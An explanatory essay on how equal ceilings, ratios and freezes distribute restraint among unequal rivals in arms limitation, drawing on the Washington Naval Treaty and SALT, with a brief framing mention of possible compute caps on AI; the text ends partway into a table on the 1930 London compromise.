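# Equal ceilings and frozen inequalities in arms limitation, and what they imply for limits on AI

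## What a ceiling does to unequal rivals

In arms limitation, states agree to cap the number, size or type of weapons they hold. These states are seldom equally strong, so they have to decide whether each gets the same limit or one that reflects the force it already has. Governments have argued over that choice since at least the 1920s. It now arises again in proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI), for instance by capping the computing power that developers may use to train a model, because a few firms and states are well ahead of the rest.

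The historical argument draws mainly on three cases. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922, the United States, the British Empire and Japan accepted battleship tonnages in the ratio 5:5:3, with France and Italy lower still. On 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an Interim Agreement that froze American and Soviet missile forces at unequal levels. Later that year, Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to pass the Jackson Amendment, which asked that any future treaty set American limits no lower than Soviet ones.

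### Ceilings, ratios and freezes

A ceiling is the largest number or tonnage of a weapon that a party may hold, and a party can stay far below it and still comply with the agreement. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1987) records a meeting in which American and Soviet officials discussed a Soviet promise to halve throw-weight, the payload a missile can deliver. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, asked whether the Americans meant that both sides should cut by half. Ron Lehman, one of the American negotiators, said no, the Soviet Union would cut, and the level it reached would become the ceiling for both countries. Akhromeyev remarked that one side could then have more throw-weight than the other. Paul Nitze replied for the Americans that either side's actual level could be lower than the ceiling, and Akhromeyev did not object. He had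 first understood the proposal as a proportional cut, but the Americans were offering an equal ceiling, which requires no reduction from a party already below it.

A ratio sets the proportion between the parties' ceilings but not how high those ceilings are. Ceilings of 500 and 300 have a 5:3 ratio, and so do ceilings of 100 and 60.

A freeze holds each party at its present level, so existing inequalities remain. In practice, a freeze often allows some changes. In its summary page *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Federation of American Scientists writes that the 1972 agreement "essentially" froze launchers on both sides. The qualifier is needed because each party could still add submarine launchers up to an agreed level if it dismantled older launchers in exchange.

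### The weapons that negotiators counted

The naval powers counted the tonnage of capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet. They measured it as "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve boiler water. For new construction, the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from Foreign Relations of the United States, defines a capital ship as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun wider than 8 inches.

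Fifty years later the two superpowers counted delivery vehicles, the missile launchers and bombers that could carry nuclear weapons to the other side's territory. The 1979 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, in the American Presidency Project's text) covers land-based launchers of missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometres, launchers on submarines, and heavy bombers, which it lists by type (the B-52 and B-1 on the American side, the Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev on the Soviet). A launcher is a silo or a submarine's tube, and the destructive power of the missile inside can vary greatly. A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) carries several warheads, each aimed at its own target. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), talking points attributed to Henry Kissinger's office, put the gain from MIRVs on America's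 Minuteman land-based missiles at roughly 1,000 warheads, from about 1,100 to about 2,100, without any new launchers. The other common measure is throw-weight, which the SALT II text defines as the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles, the devices that release and aim them, and the aids that help them get past defences.

Negotiators can cap each type of weapon separately or set a single total across several types. An equal aggregate is a total of the second kind that is the same for each party and lets each choose its own mix. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* traces the main example to a meeting at Vladivostok in November 1974, where Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the same overall number of missile launchers and heavy bombers for both countries. SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed on 18 June 1979, kept the idea.

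Sub-limits within an overall limit reduce each side's freedom to choose its mix of weapons, and the burden of an equal sub-limit can fall mostly on one side. Akhromeyev made that complaint at the 1987 meeting about a proposed cap of 3,300 warheads on land-based missiles. He conceded that the cap formally applied to both countries, but said it amounted to a Soviet concession because of how the Soviet Union had built its forces. Nitze answered that the United States would have to change its forces too. Both points can be true, and a single number for each party doesn't show how much each would have to change.

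### Headroom and restraint

Three quantities are enough to compare these rules. For each party, let F be its existing strength, the force it has when the agreement is made. Let L be its limit. Let N be its projected force, what it would have built by the end of the agreement had there been none. Then:

headroom = L − F

restraint = N − L

Headroom is how much a party may still add, and it is negative when the party must cut. Restraint is how much the agreement reduces what the party would otherwise have had. The two add up to N − F, the growth that would have happened without the agreement, so an agreement in effect divides that growth into a part it permits and a part it prevents.

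Suppose state A holds 100 units of some weapon and state B holds 60, for a total of 160. Here is what five possible agreements would do.

| Rule | Limit for A | Limit for B | Headroom for A | Headroom for B | Permitted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Proportional cut of one fifth | 80 | 48 | −20 | −12 | 128 |
| Equal ceilings at 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | +40 | 200 |
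| Equal ceilings at 80 | 80 | 80 | −20 | +20 | 160 |
| Equal ceilings at 60 | 60 | 60 | −40 | 0 | 120 |

Under the freeze, neither side scraps anything and A keeps its lead of 40. The proportional cut preserves the 5:3 ratio and shrinks the lead to 32. It gives both sides a grievance, A because it scraps more units and B because it scraps units although it is already behind.

An equal ceiling of 100 is the easiest for A to sign, since A gives up only its guaranteed lead. But it raises the permitted total a quarter above the freeze, even though the agreement is meant to limit arms. A ceiling of 80 keeps the same total as the freeze, but A has to scrap 20 units and B may build 20. A ceiling of 60 is the only one of the three that lets neither side build more, and it requires A to scrap 40 units while B scraps none.

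This holds for any pair of unequal forces. Under a common ceiling L, the smaller side, B, can add forces until it reaches L. Equal limits therefore permit no build-up only if L is no higher than B's current force, and the leader must then scrap at least its entire lead.

People sometimes confuse this test with a weaker one, which is whether the permitted total exceeds the present total. Under equal ceilings the permitted total is 2L, so this happens only when L is above the average of the two forces, which is 80 in the example. A ceiling of 70 lowers the total from 160 to 140 but lets B build 10 more. Both a supporter who calls that a reduction and a critic who calls it a licence to build have the figures right. With a ceiling above 100 both states may build, and at 120 the permitted total is 240.

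If an equal ceiling allows no build-up, the smallest force sets its level, and with more than two parties that force may be very small. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, said that China would happily join nuclear talks if the United States were ready to "come down to the Chinese level", and added that he knew this would not happen. The Arms Control Association, in *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*, gave the American and Russian stocks at the time as about 6,000 warheads each, including retired ones, against roughly 300 for China. On those figures, equal ceilings with no build-up would have required the United States and Russia to scrap 95 percent of their warheads. Equal ceilings that kept the combined total unchanged would have been 4,100 each, allowing China to increase its stock more than thirteenfold.

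### Measuring against the future

Headroom is the gap between a limit and what a side has now. Whether it amounts to a real licence to build depends on N, the level that side would reach without the agreement, which nobody can observe. With equal ceilings at 100, if A has stopped building and B is adding 10 units a year, B would go from 60 to 110 over five years without an agreement. The ceiling lets B add 40 units and stops it from adding the last 10. If B were adding only 2 a year, it would reach 70. The ceiling would then be 30 units above anything B was going to build, and it would restrain neither side.

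If B was heading for 110, a freeze takes 50 units from B's projected force and nothing from A's. Equal ceilings at 80 permit the same total of 160 and so also remove 50 units, but they take 20 from A and 30 from B. Measured against where each party was heading, a freeze can be the most lopsided rule of all, even though it seems to treat them alike when only present forces are counted. It favours a leader who has finished building over a rival in the middle of a programme.

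N − L corresponds to what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call a treaty's "depth of cooperation", the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They concede that any estimate of what states would have done is crude, and they offer two: the status quo at signing, or the trend of the preceding years extended forward. If we use the status quo, N equals F, so restraint is headroom with the sign reversed and every unit of headroom counts as a failure of the agreement. If N follows the trend instead, a ceiling well above present forces may still restrain states.

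Much of the American argument over SALT I was about what to compare the agreed levels with. William Van Cleave, a political scientist who had advised the American delegation, opposed the agreements in testimony to a Senate committee in July 1972 (Van Cleave 1972, *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*). He said the administration compared the agreed levels with those it expected in five years without an agreement, whereas critics compared them with the balance when the talks began. He also disputed the administration's projection. The freeze allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines. Officials now warned of more than 90 without it, but Van Cleave calculated from earlier Defense Department reports that the figure would have been 66 to 69. The agreement therefore prevented some 28 or more submarines on the officials' projection,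 and between 4 and 7 on his. Van Cleave had an interest in the lower figure and the administration in the higher one. Neither could prove its projection, as is usual in arguments about what would have happened without an agreement.

F is easier to know, but people still dispute it because weapons take years to build. Suppose B has 60 finished units and 15 half-built. If the half-built ones count, a freeze sets B's limit at 75. If they don't, B must abandon them. SALT II devoted an article to what counted, which included weapons in storage, under overhaul and in the final stage of construction. For submarine launchers, that stage began with the boat's sea trials.

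The date of a freeze also matters, because a freeze favors whichever side is ahead at the time. According to Van Cleave, a freeze in November 1969, when the SALT talks opened, would have preserved some American numerical advantage, and press reports suggested that by August 1970 the United States had offered equal levels instead. The freeze the two governments agreed on in 1972 left the Soviet Union ahead in launchers.

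Downs and colleagues argue that deeper limits are also harder to sustain, because the more a treaty restrains states, the more each gains by cheating and the heavier the retaliation needed to deter it. In their worked example, two states would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. The example concerns tariffs, but they mean the argument to cover arms treaties as well. If B was heading for 110, equal ceilings at 60 would take 40 units from A and 50 from B, and each would have a strong reason to cheat. Equal ceilings at 100 would take 10 units from B and none from A. Both states would probably comply with those, but their compliance would be little evidence of how much the agreement had achieved.

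## The Washington Treaty's 5:5:3 ratio and the measure of existing strength

After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued the large battleship programmes they had begun during it, and Britain came under pressure to match them. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), this race was the immediate reason the Americans called a conference. The building strained the budgets of all three countries, by then the only major naval powers. A deep recession had also made cuts in military spending popular with American voters (Somogyi and Blanton, *The Washington Naval Treaty*, 2022).

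### Hughes's plan

The delegates who met in Washington on 12 November 1921 expected a formal opening session. Instead, Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, presented a plan listing each ship that the United States, Britain and Japan should keep.

His speech, which the US Senate printed two days later in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), set out four principles. The three powers would abandon all the capital ships they were building or planning. They would also scrap some of their older ships. The limits would take account of each power's existing strength. Finally, capital-ship tonnage would be the measure of a navy, and each power's allowance of smaller warships would be proportional to it. Hughes also wanted a "naval holiday" of at least ten years in which nobody would build capital ships.

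Hughes chose existing strength as the base because he thought any other base would restart the naval race. He argued that every nation was equally free to compete and could find grounds for wanting more, so if one power claimed a larger fleet because of its needs, its rivals would claim the same right. But his definition of existing strength included work already done on unfinished ships, and most of the later dispute with Japan was about whether to count that work.

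The plan would have removed the following ships. The tonnage of the unfinished ships is what they would have displaced when complete.

| | Older ships | Tons | Unfinished or planned ships | Tons | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 227,740 | 15 | 618,000 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 19 | 411,375 | 4 | 172,000 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 10 | 159,828 | 7 | 289,100 | 448,928 |

The Spectator (1921) reported the total as 66 ships, which is the sum of these figures without Britain's four planned battlecruisers. The table leaves out eight more ships that Japan had not started and would also have dropped.

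The United States offered to give up the most tonnage, but almost three quarters of it was in unfinished ships. For Britain the proportions were roughly reversed. The American offer was still costly because the United States had already spent more than $330 million on its 15 unfinished ships, some of which were 60 to 80 percent complete or further along.

The plan would have let the United States keep 18 capital ships totaling 500,650 tons, Britain 22 totaling 604,450 tons, and Japan 10 totaling 299,700 tons. It capped their replacements at a total of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 tons for Japan. Britain could start with about a fifth more tonnage than the United States, and the two would become equal only as new ships replaced old ones. The Evening Post (1921), reporting similar figures in December, explained that people regarded the two fleets as equal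 in value because the British ships were less modern.

### What counts as a ship

Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the plan in principle but asked for slightly more than 60 percent of the larger navies' tonnage, which he said Japan's geographical position justified. The Japanese navy wanted 70 percent because its planners had calculated that they needed at least that much to win a war in the western Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* says that American planners insisted on no more than 60 percent. The two navies broadly agreed on the strategic calculation, so neither wanted to concede the ten points.

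Hughes refused to discuss needs. In a State Department telegram to the ambassador in Tokyo, he maintained that the Americans had simply taken naval strength as it stood, with credit for work done on unfinished ships, and had not selected a ratio for Japan. A half-built ship counted for half its tonnage. Hughes said the result was nearer 10 to 5 than 10 to 6, and that the United States had offered 10 to 6 to be generous.

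The Japanese delegation also appealed to existing strength, but it initially put the actual ratio of British, American and Japanese strength at 147:100:70.5, according to 1914-1918-online.

The tonnages in Hughes's plan allow a rough check on both claims. A power's finished fleet is the ships he wanted it to keep plus the older ships he wanted it to scrap, and its total tonnage can be calculated with or without the unfinished ships. The Japanese battleship *Mutsu*, of 33,800 tons, needs separate treatment because Hughes classed it as merely launched and Japan considered it complete.

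| What counts | United States | Britain | Japan | Ratio (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ships without *Mutsu* | 728,390 | 1,015,825 | 459,528 | 100 : 139 : 63 |
| Finished ships with *Mutsu* | 728,390 | 1,015,825 | 493,328 | 100 : 139 : 68 |
| Finished and unfinished ships, all at full tonnage | 1,346,390 | 1,187,825 | 748,628 | 100 : 88 : 56 |

The second row comes fairly close to the Japanese figures, so the delegation was probably counting something like finished ships only. The British column is somewhat too high because Britain had already scrapped a few of the older ships on Hughes's list. The third row counts the same ships plus the unfinished ones. Japan's share falls by 12 points, and Britain drops from well ahead of the United States to behind it.

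The American method lies between these rows, because it gave partial credit. Let p be the fraction of the work already done on a country's unfinished ships. Then:

Japan's share = (Japan's finished tonnage + p(Japan) × its unfinished tonnage) ÷ (US finished tonnage + p(US) × its unfinished tonnage)

With *Mutsu* counted as finished, Japan had 493,328 finished tons and 255,300 unfinished, against 728,390 and 618,000 for the United States. If both countries' unfinished ships were on average half built, Japan had 60 percent of the American tonnage. If the American ships were half built and the Japanese ones only a quarter built, it had 54 percent, which is what Hughes meant by "nearer 10–5". These fractions are only illustrative, but Japan's programme was probably less advanced. Two of the six Japanese ships in this calculation had no keel yet, only some assembled material.

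"Existing strength" could therefore mean any ratio from about 54 to about 70 percent. Each government chose a way of counting that gave roughly the ratio its navy already wanted, or in the American case a lower one that Hughes could round up as a favour.

If unfinished ships earned no credit, the United States would have to scrap 15 hulls and get nothing for them in the ratio, and any power in the middle of a building programme would do better to finish its ships before negotiating. But a hull on a slipway can't fight, and giving it credit assumes that somebody will pay to finish it. That was doubtful in the American case, given the recession and the public mood. If Congress had refused the money, the United States would have received credit for ships it would never have. Whether to count unfinished ships therefore depends partly on a judgement about future strength, though Hughes presented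 his base as a plain fact about the present.

The result for Britain fits this reading better than it fits Hughes's description. Britain had by far the largest fleet afloat in 1921, so a ratio based only on ships at sea would have given it the highest ceiling. Instead, it accepted equality with the United States. According to 1914-1918-online, the British most feared a continued race in which they would finish third, behind the United States and Japan, so they gave up a lead they expected to lose anyway.

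The Japanese government settled the argument by transferring the ratio from its naval experts to its delegation. Warren, the American ambassador in Tokyo, cabled in December that the foreign minister, Uchida, had told the Privy Council that the delegation would now handle the ratio as part of a larger question. Members of the Council understood that Japan would not insist on 70 percent. Uchida linked the concession to a wider Pacific settlement that included limits on fortified bases.

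### The battleship *Mutsu*

Japan accepted the ratio but still wanted to keep *Mutsu*. *Disarmament*, a press cable of 14 December, described the acceptance as unconditional but said it came with an "earnest plea" from Katō for the ship. Japanese newspapers argued that *Mutsu* was already in commission and so in the same position as the American battleship *California*, which Hughes meant to keep. Donations from schoolchildren had largely paid for *Mutsu*, and scrapping it would have badly hurt public morale, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site.

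At 33,800 tons, *Mutsu* made little difference to the total, but it was one of the most powerful battleships afloat. Naval Gazing points out that Hughes's original plan left each of the three powers one "post-Jutland" ship, whose design drew on the 1916 battle between the British and German fleets: Britain's *Hood*, America's *Maryland* and Japan's *Nagato*, the sister ship of *Mutsu*. If Japan kept both sisters, it would have two such ships and its rivals one each. In an official statement of 15 December, printed in *Smaller Navies*, Hughes conceded that the difference in tonnage was small but said that the difference in efficiency was considerable. Japan's request was nearly harmless when measured by tonnage, as the plan did, and Hughes objected because that measure left out quality.

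The negotiators solved this by letting all three powers have more new ships. Japan kept *Mutsu* and agreed to scrap the older *Settsu*, of 20,800 tons. The United States would complete two battleships of 32,600 tons each that were about 90 percent finished, and then scrap *North Dakota* and *Delaware*, of 20,000 tons each. Britain had no suitable ships under construction, so it was allowed to build two new ones of up to 35,000 tons each. When they were ready, it would scrap four older ships totaling 91,500 tons.

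The three powers added five modern ships totaling up to 169,000 tons and gave up seven old ones totaling 152,300 tons. Total tonnage therefore rose by only about 17,000 tons, but the agreement no longer stopped all building immediately. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) criticizes this outcome and traces the chain of demands back to Japan's insistence on one ship.

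The exchange saved a ship that mattered a great deal to the Japanese public, but it weakened Japan's position relative to the United States. Under Hughes's first plan, Japan, the United States and Britain would each have had one post-Jutland ship. After the settlement Japan had two and the others had three each. Japan's tonnage also fell relative to America's for the time being. Hughes's plan would have left Japan 299,700 tons against 500,650, or 60 percent, while the treaty left it 301,320 tons against 525,850, or 57 percent.

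The ceilings also rose by 5 percent, from 500,000 tons to 525,000 for the United States and Britain and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan, so the ratio stayed at 5:5:3. Somogyi and Blanton, writing for the US Navy, give the earlier figures as the treaty's limits, but both the American text and the official British print, FCDO (1924), have 525,000.

### France and Italy

Hughes's opening plan contained no figures for France and Italy. He said that the war had created extraordinary conditions affecting their navies' existing strength, and proposed that the conference deal with the two navies later. In effect he admitted that existing strength, the measure he was applying to the other three powers, would produce odd limits for France and Italy.

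The French made the same point more forcefully. France had stopped building battleships during the war while its industry supplied the armies on land, so its fleet in 1921 was smaller and older than it would otherwise have been. French delegates objected to fixing their country's rank for years to come on the basis of such a navy. Their argument resembles the one about freezing forces on a particular date, since France had fallen behind temporarily and was counted before it could recover.

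The Spectator of 24 December reported that, once the three leading powers had settled their ratio, French delegates asked for the right to build ten battleships of 35,000 tons each during the naval holiday, so that their fleet would be as strong as Japan's. The ten ships would have totaled 350,000 tons, more than Japan's ceiling and twice what France eventually got. The magazine was unsure whether the claim was anything more than a formality.

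Hughes appealed directly to Aristide Briand, the French prime minister. France had seven dreadnoughts, battleships with a uniform battery of heavy guns that had made earlier types obsolete after 1906. They came to about 164,000 tons. Hughes argued that if France cut this in the same proportion as the United States was cutting its own fleet, it would be left with 102,000 tons. If France also counted its pre-dreadnoughts, it would go from 221,000 tons to 136,000. The conference was asking for neither reduction and would allow France 175,000 tons. He added that France could not attain a higher relative position in any case, because richer countries would outbuild it if the race went on.

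Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, instead pointed out that France's navy had been only a third of the size of Britain's before the war. France's ceiling of 175,000 tons was likewise exactly a third of Britain's 525,000. This comparison answers the French objection better than Hughes's arithmetic does, because it uses a base that the war had not distorted. France could still say that a pre-war ratio was no more natural than any other, but it could no longer blame its low figure on the war alone.

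Briand gave way on capital ships within days, but he did not accept the same proportion for cruisers, torpedo craft and submarines, which the French regarded as defensive. The conference never agreed on a limit to total tonnage for any of those types.

Italy asked for the same ceiling as France and for the lowest figure possible, and France agreed to the equal ceiling. In the treaty's list of ships to retain, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, the seven French dreadnoughts total 164,500 metric tons and Italy's six modern ships total 132,400. A strict application of Hughes's third principle, which was based on existing strength, would have put Italy about a fifth below France.

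The treaty made other allowances for France and Italy. The general order to dispose of all capital ships not on the retained lists applied only to the United States, the British Empire and Japan. France and Italy could begin building new ships in 1927 and 1929, while the other three, apart from the ships in the *Mutsu* settlement, had to wait until late 1931. France and Italy could also fit thicker armour and larger guns to their existing ships, which the others could not do, with a minor exception for Britain. The negotiators therefore gave the wartime gap some weight in the timetable but none in the ratio.

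Whether the ceiling of 175,000 tons (177,800 metric tons) was a cut or an increase for France and Italy depends on which ships one counts. France's full retained list came to 221,170 metric tons, about 43,000 above the ceiling, but its dreadnoughts alone were 13,300 below it. Italy was 5,000 above the ceiling on its full list and about 45,000 below it without its oldest ships. The second count is probably the better guide to what the ceiling meant for each navy, since the old ships were due to be retired anyway.

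### How deep the cuts went

The comparison is clearer for the three main powers, because their ceilings were below their existing fleets by any method of counting. The table below shows each power's headroom, which is its ceiling minus its existing force, using the finished tonnages given earlier, including *Mutsu*.

| | Ceiling | Headroom, finished ships only | Headroom, with unfinished ships at full tonnage |
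|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | −203,390 (−28%) | −821,390 (−61%) |
| Britain | 525,000 | −490,825 (−48%) | −662,825 (−56%) |
| Japan | 315,000 | −178,328 (−36%) | −433,628 (−58%) |

Every figure is a reduction. The treaty set unequal limits but also required the stronger powers to destroy more tonnage than the weaker one, which is one reason Hughes could call the sacrifices fair. With unfinished ships included, each of the three powers gave up between 56 and 61 percent of its tonnage, so the agreement looks much like a proportional cut. On finished ships alone, Britain gave up nearly half of its fleet and the United States little more than a quarter, so a British admiral who cared about ships at sea had good reason to think his navy had given up the most.

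These ceilings would have applied in full only at the end of a long replacement schedule. The treaty let powers replace a ship 20 years after its completion, and with a few exceptions they could not lay down a replacement before November 1931. Until then, the treaty's lists of named ships set the size of each fleet. The British list came to 558,950 tons after the two new ships, about 34,000 above the ceiling. Japan's came to 301,320 tons, 13,680 below its ceiling, but the naval holiday barred Japan from adding a ship to use that room. At the end of the schedule, the United States and Britain would each have had 15 ships of 35,000 tons and Japan nine.

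The powers did dispose of the ships on the lists. Each had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make a condemned ship unfit for combat, which included removing its guns and turrets, and eighteen months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. The treaty took effect in August 1923, when the governments deposited their ratifications, but Japan had already begun. *Naval Armaments*, a press cable from December 1922, relayed a report by the American ambassador in Tokyo that Japan had stopped work on four capital ships under construction and partly dismantled eleven others.

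The critic of April 1922 was not impressed by the tonnage to be destroyed. He put it at 1,645,810 tons, and said that more than half consisted of ships too old, slow or weakly armed to fight in a modern fleet. Some American naval authorities had wanted for years to get rid of 15 of the 17 finished American battleships that the treaty condemned, because they were a drain on the navy. Hughes's figures support the critic's estimate of the proportion of older ships. Those in the original plan came to about 799,000 tons, and the seven that the powers gave up for *Mutsu* and its counterparts bring this to roughly 951,000.

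He concluded that the treaty barely reduced the effective strength of the three fleets and merely prevented their further growth. He meant this as a criticism, but preventing growth is a large part of what an arms agreement can do. A treaty's restraint is the difference between what a power would have built and what it is allowed to have. Most of the restraint in this treaty came from the unfinished ships, which were the most modern and expensive, so its size depends on how many of them the powers would have completed. If Congress would have stopped funding the American programme anyway, the United States gave up less than the 618,000 tons in Hughes's plan. If Congress would have kept funding it, Japan would probably have faced a much larger American fleet than the one the treaty allowed.

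The treaty set no limits on total tonnage for cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Hughes had proposed such limits, again in the ratio 5:5:3. The United States and Britain would each have been allowed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, and Japan 270,000 and 54,000. The treaty limited the size and guns of an individual cruiser, but a power could build as many as it liked.

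The treaty did set a ceiling on aircraft carriers, but here the same 5:5:3 ratio had the opposite effect. Hughes had suggested 80,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 48,000 for Japan. The treaty raised these limits to 135,000 and 81,000, and gave France and Italy 60,000 each. Existing carriers were few and small, and the treaty classed them as experimental, so their owners could replace them at any time. Almost the whole allowance was therefore available for new ships. Somogyi and Blanton observe that the powers had used nearly all of their battleship tonnage and very little of their carrier tonnage, which encouraged them to build carriers. Each power could also convert two condemned capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, both of which Hughes had put on his list for scrapping.

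## Why Japan accepted a lower limit and later refused it

Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of American battleship tonnage, but its government accepted 60 percent. Katō Tomosaburō, who was both navy minister and chief delegate, was largely responsible for the decision. Thirteen years later Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty, and its ambassador told the State Department that Japan wanted to do away with the ratio system.

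### Katō's reasons for signing

Katō had drawn up the navy's "eight-eight" plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, but he doubted that Japan could pay for it. In a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, the historian Sadao Asada uses Japanese records to reconstruct the navy's internal quarrels. He quotes Katō telling a parliamentary budget committee in February 1919 that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "we are simply not up to it". A postwar recession followed, and Asada supposes that Katō welcomed the conference as a chance to halt the naval race.

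The civilian government also wanted the savings. Takahashi Korekiyo, who became prime minister the day after the conference opened, preferred to spend on infrastructure and education. According to The National Interest, he told parliament that the agreement would let Japan cut military spending and have a little left over.

Katō also concluded from the First World War that industry and commerce now decided wars between great powers, so no navy would be large enough without them. He therefore wanted Japan to keep a peacetime force in proportion to its means and rely on diplomacy to avoid war with the United States. The likely alternative to 60 percent was also worse for Japan. If both countries had finished their 1921 programmes, Japan's ratio would have been about 56 percent, and the United States could have gone on building. A Japanese official who expected Congress to stop paying for battleships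 would have had a better case for holding out.

Prime Minister Hara, Takahashi's predecessor, had chosen Katō as chief delegate because he believed nobody else could restrain the navy. In July 1921 a navy committee told Katō that Japan "absolutely requires" 70 percent or more, and he ignored it. In Washington, a dissenting admiral secretly had a telegraph officer cable objections to the Naval General Staff, which planned operations. Katō had already won the approval of the government and of Fleet Admiral Tōgō, the hero of Japan's 1905 victory over the Russian fleet.

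### What Japan got in Article XIX

Katō thought American bases in the Philippines and Guam mattered more than a few points in the ratio. In return for accepting 60 percent, he obtained Article XIX, in which the United States, Britain and Japan promised not to add to their fortifications and naval bases on certain Pacific islands.

The U.S. Naval Institute's history of the naval treaties explains that, without forward bases for fuel and repairs, an American fleet would have reached Japanese waters weaker, which improved Japan's odds in a battle there. Katō accepted a lower ceiling on ships but got a limit on bases that hurt the United States more than Japan. This was an early case of offsetting asymmetries, unequal limits in which one side's advantage in one area balances the other's advantage elsewhere.

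The concession was easy for Hughes because he believed that Congress would refuse to pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. According to The National Interest, the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. Some Americans resented it. A contributor to the U.S. Naval Institute's journal complained in 1928 that the Japanese press had made Japan's terms clear in September 1921, and that the limits on bases had badly upset the balance of force that the 5:5:3 ratio was meant to express.

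American codebreakers in an office known as the "black chamber" also helped Hughes. The Japanese cables they read confirmed press reports from Tokyo about what it would take for Japan to accept 60 percent. The obvious way to use this knowledge was to hold firm on tonnage and give way on bases, as Hughes did.

### The case for 70 percent

Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert and no relation of the minister, was the admiral who cabled his objections to Tokyo. His argument began with the advantage the US Navy would need to cross the Pacific, cut off Japan's trade and win. The Naval General Staff had concluded from intelligence reports, including an American war plan obtained in October 1920, that this was at least three to two. If Japan had 70 percent of American strength, the American advantage would be 1.43 to 1, which was too small, but at 60 percent it would be 1.67 to 1, which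 was enough. Kanji thought the two navies insisted on different ratios because they shared this calculation.

The calculation assumed that the American fleet would sail west early in a war and fight one decisive battle near Japan. Some Japanese officers doubted this. If the United States held its main fleet back until it had built overwhelming strength, the peacetime ratio would make little difference.

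Both admirals based their arguments on the strength of American industry but drew opposite conclusions. Tomosaburō concluded that Japan should hold the United States to a ceiling and stay out of war. Kanji reasoned that the United States could manage with a modest peacetime fleet because its factories could turn to warships soon after a war began, while a poorer country needed its ships ready at the start. By that reasoning, even equal ceilings would favour the richer side.

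Kanji also argued that Japan, as a sovereign state, had a right to parity, so it had already conceded a good deal by asking for only 70 percent. He accused the Americans of dictating an "unequal treaty", a phrase that recalled the agreements Western powers had forced on Japan in the nineteenth century. Tomosaburō cabled Tokyo that Anglo-American coercion was a fantasy that had never occurred to the delegates. But resentment extended beyond the navy. *Spirit of Japan* (Taranaki Daily News, December 1921) described a movement in the upper house of parliament to bring down the cabinet because Japan had lost too much prestige.

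These two arguments lead to different numbers, since about 70 percent is enough if the aim is to be safe from an American attack, but equal rank requires 100 percent. The navy's official demand in the 1920s was 70 percent, but officers who thought as Kanji did could always argue for parity instead.

### The split in the navy

Tomosaburō became prime minister in June 1922 and died in August 1923. He had wanted to open the post of navy minister to civilians and put the Naval General Staff under the ministry, but neither reform succeeded. The treaty had cut short many naval careers, and the class that entered the Naval Academy in 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one. In February 1923 the government approved a new defence policy that named the United States as the chief hypothetical enemy and called a clash inevitable sooner or later.

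Asada describes two groups that formed around the two men's views. Officers in the Navy Ministry mostly defended the treaties, while Kanji's followers in the Naval General Staff and the fleet saw them as a danger to national defence. When Kanji took command of the Combined Fleet in December 1926, he tried to make up for missing ships with constant night exercises. In August 1927 four cruisers collided during one of these exercises, causing 120 casualties. Kanji told his commanders that the navy needed even more of this training.

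The Washington Treaty had not limited the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and the next dispute was over these "auxiliary" vessels. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, the Japanese delegates provisionally accepted 65 percent of British and American strength in cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, which came to about 68.7 percent overall. The vice-minister in Tokyo, Ōsumi Mineo, an ally of Kanji's, rejected this because it fell short of 70 percent. His rejection had little effect, because the conference collapsed over a quarrel between the British and the Americans about cruisers.

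Most senior officers still did not want to leave the Washington Treaty. In September 1928 a navy committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburō judged it "on the whole advantageous" to Japan. The committee argued that because the United States and Britain were so much richer, Japan gained by holding them to the 10:10:6 ratio, even though its own limit was lower. But the committee also held that a 70 percent ratio in auxiliary vessels was essential to Japan's survival, so the ratio became an issue again at the London conference of 1930.

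By then heavy cruisers, ships of up to 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, had reduced the value of Article XIX. A Naval General Staff study of late 1929 pointed out that these ships had the range to link the Philippines, Guam, Hawaii, Samoa and the Aleutians without new bases, and that Japan was rapidly losing the advantage of distance. Katō Tomosaburō had accepted a lower ceiling in exchange for limits on bases, but longer-range ships made the bases less important while the ceiling did not change.

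In March 1930 an American senator, David Reed, and a Japanese diplomat, Matsudaira Tsuneo, worked out a compromise that came close to meeting one of the Japanese navy's three demands but fell well short of the other two.

| | Navy's demand | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
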